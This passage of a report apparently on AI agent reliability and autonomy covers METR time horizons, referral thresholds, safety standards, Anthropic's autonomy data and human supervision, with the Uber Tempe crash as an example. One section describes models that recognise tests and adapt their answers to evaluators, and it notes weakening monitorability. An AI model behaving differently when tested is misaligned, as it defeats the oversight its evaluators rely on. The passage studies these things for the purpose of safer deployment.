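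These results are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating a failure rate. With five runs of each of 26 tasks, or 130 in total, even a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 2%, by the 3/*p* rule. Repeated runs of the same task are also weaker evidence than runs of different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program per benchmark, and the same model could have given different results in a different program. All three companies have since released newer models.

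### How task length affects success

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how hard a task an agent can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by timing people doing them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons use human working time to measure a task's difficulty, and do not measure how long the agent works.

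GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR's figures as given by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. After METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is so wide because few of the tasks are that long.

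In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

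Either Agent A or Agent B could produce the averages behind these horizons. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In a simple model where an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. At 99.98%, the retailer's limit for wrong refunds, the horizon is about 12 seconds. The real horizon falls even faster at first, since the estimates for Opus 4.6 at 80% success were closer to one hour than to four. The 12-second figure is not a literal estimate, but an agent with a long 50%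 horizon can still make frequent errors on short tasks.

The horizons also depend on how long the tasks take people, which is uncertain. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the estimated speed of progress by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

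Agents have done much worse on companies' own work than such horizons suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on coding agents in the company's research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that he and others extrapolated from METR's. The extrapolated 80% horizon for the best models in September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

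Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so one would expect a shorter horizon at a company. But OpenAI's figures, like METR's, suggest that the tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are far shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time.

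The newest models have the same problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

### Whether more capable models make these measures redundant

A natural objection to the Princeton framework is that good enough models will be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report certainty every time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes much of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

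The two groups mean different things by reliability. For METR, an agent is more reliable when fewer mistakes derail it during a long task, which raises its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues look at how the remaining failures are distributed. They accept that the objection holds for an agent with perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that harder benchmarks will keep replacing the ones models solve. As long as accuracy is imperfect, two agents with the same success rate can differ as Agents A and B do.

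The objection has more mathematical support than this reply suggests, because outcome consistency and the Brier score both depend partly on accuracy. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that always states its own average success rate scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time, though in both cases its confidence is useless for choosing which results to check. This makes the small improvement in reliability more striking, because better accuracy alone should have raised the scores somewhat.

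In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they would need to see a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% in high-stakes autonomous work before they stopped treating reliability as a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that rate, but they list reasons they could be wrong. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They consider this unrealistic because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

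Even 99.999% accuracy would not be enough if the remaining errors were severe. An agent that accurate would fail once in 100,000 tasks, or about once a year for the retailer. If each failure deleted a database, deletions would be 500 times as frequent as the retailer's limit of 2 in 100 million tasks. Greater accuracy can make consistency unimportant, but the retailer would still need to know what kind of errors remain.

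### When a model recognises a test

All these measurements rely on an agent behaving the same way in tests as in use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

Suppose the retailer's agent recognised all but 600 of 15,000 test refunds as tests, and followed every rule in the ones it recognised. Only the other 600 would show how it behaves in use. If it broke a rule in 2 out of 1,000 real tasks, ten times the retailer's limit, it would still have a 30% chance of completing the 600 without a violation. The retailer would then believe it had ruled out violation rates above 2 in 10,000, but 600 tasks without a violation rule out only rates above 1 in 200.

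This is close to a worst case, because a model that notices a test may not change its behavior. Recognizing a test also can't give a model an ability it lacks, so an agent that misreads a tax rule at work will probably misread it in a test too. Test results are most doubtful for rules the agent can follow but sometimes breaks, such as a rule to verify a customer's identity. Compliance, one of the measures that improved most in the Princeton study, is also the one that recognizing a test could most easily inflate.

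Failures in a test remain good evidence, since an agent that breaks a rule when it suspects a test deserves little trust when it doesn't. To make good results more informative, the retailer can build its test from real complaints, with their original spelling, dates and order records, and make the simulated payment system respond like the real one. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test to the model. Testers can also compare runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that its tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

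## Choosing how much the system may do on its own

The retailer now has a limit for each kind of error and an estimate of how often its agent makes it. Comparing the two doesn't have to produce one answer for the whole job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a job into four functions, and designers can automate each to its own degree. For a refund, the functions are:

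- gathering information, such as the complaint, the order and the delivery record
- analysing it, for example to work out whether the parcel really got lost
- deciding whether to pay, and how much
- acting, which here means sending the money

An agent that drafts refunds handles the first two functions on its own and proposes a decision, but leaves the payment to a clerk. The retailer could instead fully automate the payment but not the decision, by having the clerk decide every refund and software send the money immediately afterwards.

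Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale for deciding and acting. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to people. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that a refund suggested while the clerk is at lunch is paid when the veto period ends, instead of waiting for the clerk's approval.

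They judge a design first by its effect on the people who keep part of the job: their workload, their awareness of the situation, their readiness to check the machine, and their skills. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors come second. The effect on people comes first because automation changes the work it leaves to them. A clerk who has only approved drafts for a year may no longer be able to judge a difficult claim. A design that sends difficult claims to that clerk will work badly, however reliable the agent is on easy ones.

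Such effects are hard to predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators, agree with an earlier critic that models of this kind may not describe how people behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match practice. The four functions are therefore more useful for listing the choices than for predicting how the clerks will react.

### Comparing the rates for each action

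Suppose the retailer has tested its agent on 18,000 requests, of which 15,000 concerned lost parcels and 3,000 concerned damaged goods. It can compare the results with its limits one action at a time:

| Action | Tolerable rate | Test result | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a lost parcel | 2 in 10,000 | No errors in 15,000, so below 2 in 10,000 | Agent pays alone |
| Refund damaged goods | 2 in 10,000 | 12 errors in 3,000, or 40 in 10,000 | Agent drafts, clerk decides |
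| Delete the customer database | 2 in 100 million | No attempts in 18,000, so below 1.7 in 10,000 | Agent gets no access |

The comparison uses the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test results. The agent never tried to delete the database during the test, but the results can't rule out a failure rate thousands of times above the limit. Since refunds don't require deleting anything, the retailer loses nothing by withholding permission to delete it.

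### Grids of control and severity

Engineers often have to choose a degree of autonomy before anyone can estimate a failure rate. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, treats this as the normal situation for software. It calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and adds that historical data can't supply it. Engineers working to the standard therefore combine the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control the software has. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5:

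| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can reliably detect the problem and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: a person or another controller must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
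| 4. Influential: it informs an operator, who doesn't have to act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how thoroughly the developers must examine the software. At index 1, they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They may omit the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires none of this work. If a team skips the work required at index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk.

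A catastrophic accident is one that could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. For such accidents, autonomous and semi-autonomous software get the same index. The requirements fall only when somebody or something else has to complete the command and there are also independent backups. A clerk who clicks "approve" would not be enough to put an agent in the third row. The second row also includes software that only displays a warning, if an operator has to act on it immediately to prevent an accident.

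The grid's financial limits suit a military budget. Losses of $100,000 to $1 million count as marginal, so deleting a $500,000 database would get index 3 even if the agent acted autonomously. But the same loss would bankrupt a retailer with $300,000 in reserve. The standard lets organisations approve their own definitions, and the retailer would need to do the same.

The standard dates from 2012. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the same standard with a first set of changes. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in a Pentagon presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, that a working group had found 62 gaps and might recommend a revision F. Revision E was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force cited it in *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules.

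For a neural network, the work required at index 1 is of limited help. Developers can analyse the code that runs the network, but its behaviour depends mainly on what it has learned. A technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 5469, therefore considers how far engineers can verify the technology, in addition to what the technology does. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

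- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known.

The other side of the grid is the AI's role in relation to a safety function, such as an emergency stop:

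| Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: part of the safety system, can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
| A2: part of the safety system, can't make automated decisions (for example, diagnostics) | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
| B1: used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
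| B2: used only in development, for a function that can't | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
| C: outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known solution |
| D: separated so that it can't affect the safety function | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The additional requirements differ by role, but in every role except D, the AI must also finish learning before it is deployed. Parts of one system can belong to different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

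The report concerns electronic safety systems, so it applies to the refund agent only by analogy. Suppose ordinary code blocks any payment above a fixed amount. The agent seems closer to role C than role D, even though it can't change this code, because its mistakes determine how often the code has to block a payment. The report gives this kind of influence as an example of role C. The retailer therefore can't ignore the agent's own failure rate despite the safeguard. If the agent attempts a hundred times as many bad payments, a hundred times as many will get past an imperfect block.

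TR 5469 provides information and an example classification, not binding rules. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, whose first part will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for that part, lists three uses the part will cover: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same scope. The part containing worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

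### When to refer a single case

Both grids assign a degree of autonomy to a whole function. An agent that may pay refunds can still pass an individual case to a clerk, and a simple rule determines when it should. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right about the case, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a referral. If the agent acts, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it refers the case to a clerk who is always right, the cost is *c*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*, which means:

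*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If referring a case costs $5, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure it is right before acting when an error would cost $50, and more than 99.99% sure when an error would cost $50,000. If an error would cost less than $5, the agent should always act. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, estimates the referral cost, *c*, by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. For a clerk who costs $30 an hour and needs ten minutes for a case, *c* is $5.

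The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a system only has to determine whether *p* is above the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

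*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for agents based on language models and adds that whenever an agent acts, it is choosing not to ask for help. An agent therefore has a threshold in practice even if nobody set one. Testers can estimate it by giving the agent groups of tasks on which its accuracy differs and finding the accuracy at which it asks for help in half the cases. If that accuracy is 70% but the derived threshold is 90%, the agent acts alone too often.

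#### When the clerk also makes mistakes

If the clerk is right with probability *q*, a referral costs *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, assuming the clerk's errors are as expensive as the agent's. The agent should then act alone when:

*p* > *q* − *c*/*L*

| Cost of an error | Threshold if the clerk is always right | Threshold if the clerk is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 75% | 73% |
| $50 | 90% | 88% |
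| $500 | 99% | 97% |
| $50,000 | 99.99% | 97.99% |

The clerk's fallibility matters most when an error is expensive. If the clerk were perfect, an agent that is 99% likely to be right about a $50,000 case would have to refer it. Because the real clerk makes mistakes, referring the case has an expected loss of $1,005, compared with $500 if the agent acts. Neither is acceptable to a retailer that wants to lose no more than a cent per task. The rule picks whichever of the two options has the lower expected loss, but the retailer may need a third option, such as asking a specialist or not offering the service.

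As the loss from an error grows, the loss from referral matters less and the threshold approaches *q*. If referral adds no loss, *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that the best policy is to follow whoever is most likely to be right. This generalises a result for a single expert in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They train the classifier and the referral rule together, and can make the classifier focus on cases the expert gets wrong.

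*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also includes the cost of the remaining work. If the agent could hand over a $50 case now but would spend another $2 on computing to finish it, the threshold rises by 2/50, or 4 percentage points. With the clerk who is right 98% of the time, the threshold rises from 88% to 92%.

The clerk's accuracy also varies from case to case. Suppose a clerk with little Polish gets 60% of Polish complaints right, and the agent has an 80% chance of being right about one. If the rule uses the clerk's average accuracy of 98%, the agent will refer the case. But the correct figure is 60%, which lowers the threshold to 50%, so the agent should act. The expected loss is $10 if it acts and $25 if it refers the case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) finds the same problem when one model hands cases to another. Referring the cases in which the first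 model has the least confidence can fail if the second model does well on only some kinds of input.

#### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the true probability of being right, but the agent can supply only an estimate. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every refund doesn't help in choosing which cases to refer, even if it is well calibrated, because it refers every case at a threshold of 95% and none at 75%. An overconfident agent is worse. If it is right 90% of the time but reports 99% for every refund, and an error costs $400, it clears the threshold of 98.75% every time and loses an average of $40 per case to avoid a $5 referral.

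*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, concludes that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data. The retailer can instead choose the threshold from past results. Suppose it has records of 1,000 refunds for which an error cost $50:

| Agent's stated confidence | Cases | Errors | Loss if the agent acts | Cost of referring all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
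| 99% or more | 700 | 7 | $350 | $3,500 |
| 90% to 99% | 200 | 30 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Below 90% | 100 | 40 | $2,000 | $500 |

If the retailer trusted the agent's stated confidence, it would refer only the last group, at a total cost of $2,350. But the agent was right on only 85% of the requests in the middle group. Referring that group too lowers the total to $1,850. The best threshold may also differ between types of request. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of input.

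Past results are less useful when errors are expensive. To confirm that the agent is right 99.99% of the time when it reports that much confidence, the retailer would need 30,000 such cases without an error, by the 3/*p* rule. At ten $50,000 orders a week, that would take 58 years. The retailer should therefore refer all of these orders to the best-qualified person available, whatever the agent's confidence.

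### Actions that nobody can undo

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework for assigning work to AI agents and people. How much harm an error does depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse it, so the framework treats reversibility and criticality as separate properties of a task. Its examples of irreversible actions are making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation. It classes drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible.

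A task's criticality and reversibility affect both how the system responds to failure and what permissions its agents hold. If part of a task fails and the failure is reversible, the system may automatically give the work to another agent. If the failure is irreversible and highly critical, the system must stop at once or call a person. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine work with low criticality and high reversibility. In areas such as healthcare, it should receive access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

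Tomašev and colleagues add a third condition, that somebody must be able to check the result. If nobody can check a task as a whole, the system should divide it until somebody can check each part. Resolving a complaint, for example, is hard to check as a whole, but the retailer can divide it into finding the order, judging whether a photograph shows damage, and calculating the refund under the shop's policy. Software can check the order and the refund. The photograph requires judgement, so the retailer would give that part to a person or inspect a sample of the agent's answers.

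Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework but don't test it in an experiment or say how critical a task has to be before a person must approve it. Still, it fits Chow's rule well. A mistaken refund costs little if the retailer can recall it within a day, so *L* is small and the agent can act with less confidence, whereas the same mistake in an irreversible bank transfer costs the full amount. Short, predictable tasks with low criticality can bypass the framework's procedures, because the procedures themselves add overhead.

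### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers used the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 998,481 actions that agents took through software tools, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test the result before they release it.

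A model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some of the riskiest actions were real or part of a test. The figures are more useful as a rough picture of how Anthropic's customers use agents than as evidence that the arrangements are safe.

People were involved in 87% of the actions for the simplest goals but only 67% of those for the most complex, so harder work did not get closer supervision. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that the more complex tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise differently.

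Data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, support the second explanation. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The agent also limited its own autonomy, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

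In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode an automated check reviews each action instead of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

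In the referral rule's terms, Anthropic had found that *q* was low. In its experiment, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still let 11% of such commands through. Whether that is good enough depends on the command. The retailer's earlier limit for database deletions was 1 missed attempt in 100, and this check would miss 11.

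### Whether more automation means less control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the ten-level scale's implication that a person loses control as the machine does more. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for a high degree of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings.

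This is a good correction to the scale if automation means how much of the work a machine does. A clerk who can set refund rules, see every pending payment and stop any of them may have more control over 400 refunds a day than one who types in each refund. The experienced Claude Code users also seem to have combined more automation with more active supervision, although they may have interrupted more often because their tasks were harder.

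The conflict remains for any single decision that nobody reviews before the agent acts. The clerk can control the rules for 400 refunds without approving each one. Shneiderman's approach also works less well when there is no time for a preview, and he accepts that devices such as airbags have to act without a person's approval. Designers who follow his advice still have to decide, for each action, whether the agent must wait for a person.

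### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning agents that can write and run their own code without constraints set by a developer. Their central claim is that people face more risk as they give up more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by comparing the warning with other systems.

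Autonomy adds risk in proportion to what the system can damage, so a more autonomous system isn't always more dangerous. Chess software has more autonomy than a shuttle train but can do far less harm. If code that a refund agent can't change limits it to paying $50 without approval, the most it can lose on each unapproved payment is $50.

The argument is much stronger against the agents that Mitchell and colleagues define. If an agent can write and run any code, its developers can't list the harmful things it can do by going through its tools. They would have to rate its criticality by the worst thing anyone could do from the agent's computer with its credentials, and no feasible test would show a low enough failure rate for that. Developers can still run such an agent on an isolated machine without valuable data, but the isolation is a constraint, so the agent is no longer fully autonomous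 in Mitchell and colleagues' sense.

### What it costs to withhold autonomy

Giving a system too little autonomy also has drawbacks. Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours, whereas only 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two figures are not directly comparable. A 50% success rate is also far too low for unsupervised work.

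In Anthropic's internal data, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that results can improve while people intervene less, but not that intervening less caused the improvement. The company also reports that business users who adopted the automated check produce about 25% more code changes. Those users may have differed from the ones who didn't adopt it, and Anthropic profits when people use its agents more.

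The retailer decided to have clerks handle all damaged-goods refunds because the agent got 40 in 10,000 wrong and the limit was 2 in 10,000. Each referral costs $5 but, at $50 per error, prevents an average loss of only 20 cents. If the retailer receives 30,000 such claims a year, it will spend $150,000 on referrals to avoid $6,000 in errors, even if the clerks never make a mistake.

The retailer set the limit too strictly for $50 errors because it considered what errors cost but not what it costs to prevent them. It could have known the price of a referral before it tested the agent, so correcting the limit now is different from lowering a standard because the agent failed to meet it. The retailer should still check that $50 covers the whole loss, including the effect on customers whose valid claims the agent rejects. It should also expect more fraudulent claims once people learn that no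 clerk reads them. If each error cost $50,000, the retailer would lose an average of $200 per case at the same failure rate, and a $5 referral would be worthwhile even if the clerk caught only one error in ten.

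## Checking whether a human supervisor makes the system safe enough

When a system fails too often for its task, organizations usually have a person supervise it. The retailer's agent got 40 in 10,000 damaged-goods refunds wrong, and the original limit was 2 in 10,000. If a clerk reviews every draft, the clerk must catch at least 38 of those 40 errors, or 95%, to keep the combined error rate within the limit. The retailer therefore needs to know how often its clerks miss errors, as well as how often the agent makes them.

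### What a supervisor has to do

To stop an error, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, have time to respond and be able to act. Suppose the agent drafts a $900 refund for a $90 kettle. The clerk has to spot the extra zero, look up what the customer paid, have time to respond before the money leaves, and have a way to stop the payment. If the clerk succeeds at each step 95% of the time, provided the earlier steps succeeded, they stop only 81% of such errors. Engineers make a similar judgement about drivers when they rate controllability.

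The share of errors that a supervisor catches can fall when the system improves. Suppose a system errs once in 100 cases and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors. Developers then make the system ten times as reliable:

| Per 1,000 cases | System's errors | Share caught | Errors prevented | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Improved system, equally watchful supervisor | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
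| Improved system, less watchful supervisor | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the improved system makes 90% fewer errors than the original, but the number that get past the supervisor falls by only 30%. Supervision has also become poor value. Reviewing 1,000 cases at $5 each costs $5,000, or about $560 per error prevented with the original system and nearly $17,000 with the improved one.

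The catch rate can fall because people pay less attention when they rarely find anything, and because developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, leaving the ones that are harder to spot. Even a more alert clerk may still miss a subtle error without better information.

Supervisors can also change correct decisions to wrong ones. If the supervisor in the last row does this to one correct decision in every 1,000, about 1.7 cases per 1,000 end badly, compared with 1 per 1,000 without supervision.

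### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator all the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks usually include watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

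Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

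Taking over is also difficult without preparation or recent practice. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have lost the skill to run the plant. Yet the operator will probably have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand, but later generations wouldn't have this experience.

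Reviewing refunds is less monotonous than watching a dial, because every draft requires a decision. But if the agent makes 2 errors in 10,000 drafts, a clerk who reviews 48 drafts a day will come across an error only about twice a year.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier research. A meta-analysis published in 2014 tested part of it by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, software might only diagnose a fault in one condition and also choose the repair in another. The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is 1 if a measure always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls:

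| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but made performance worse when it failed. The harm seemed greatest when the software went from analysing information to choosing the action, where the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure is weak evidence because only two of the experiments that included this change measured performance after a failure.

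Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of experiments reasonable, but they doubt that such results predict performance in complex workplaces. The meta-analysis gives a designer good reason to expect some loss of performance when a person has to take over, but the designer can't use it to predict how large the loss will be in a particular control room or refund department.

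### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
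|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her ahead |
| 1.2 | The system registered that a collision was imminent but held back the brakes for a second, partly to let the operator take control |
| 1 | The operator looked up |
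| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The system never classified the woman correctly. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. But Uber had no obvious warning in her record. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times with the system on, and earned a reward for her performance a few months earlier.

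The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

This crash shows that a company can't count a supervisor as a safeguard just because someone is in the seat. It doesn't show that a conscientious person would have failed, because watching television at the wheel is misconduct. But the NTSB considers prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and it cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures when the failures were rare. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, so an operator could easily come to expect another uneventful trip.

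Uber later put the second operator back, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These changes make it more likely that somebody is watching, but that person would still have no more than a few seconds to understand a situation like the one in Tempe.

### When people agree with a wrong answer

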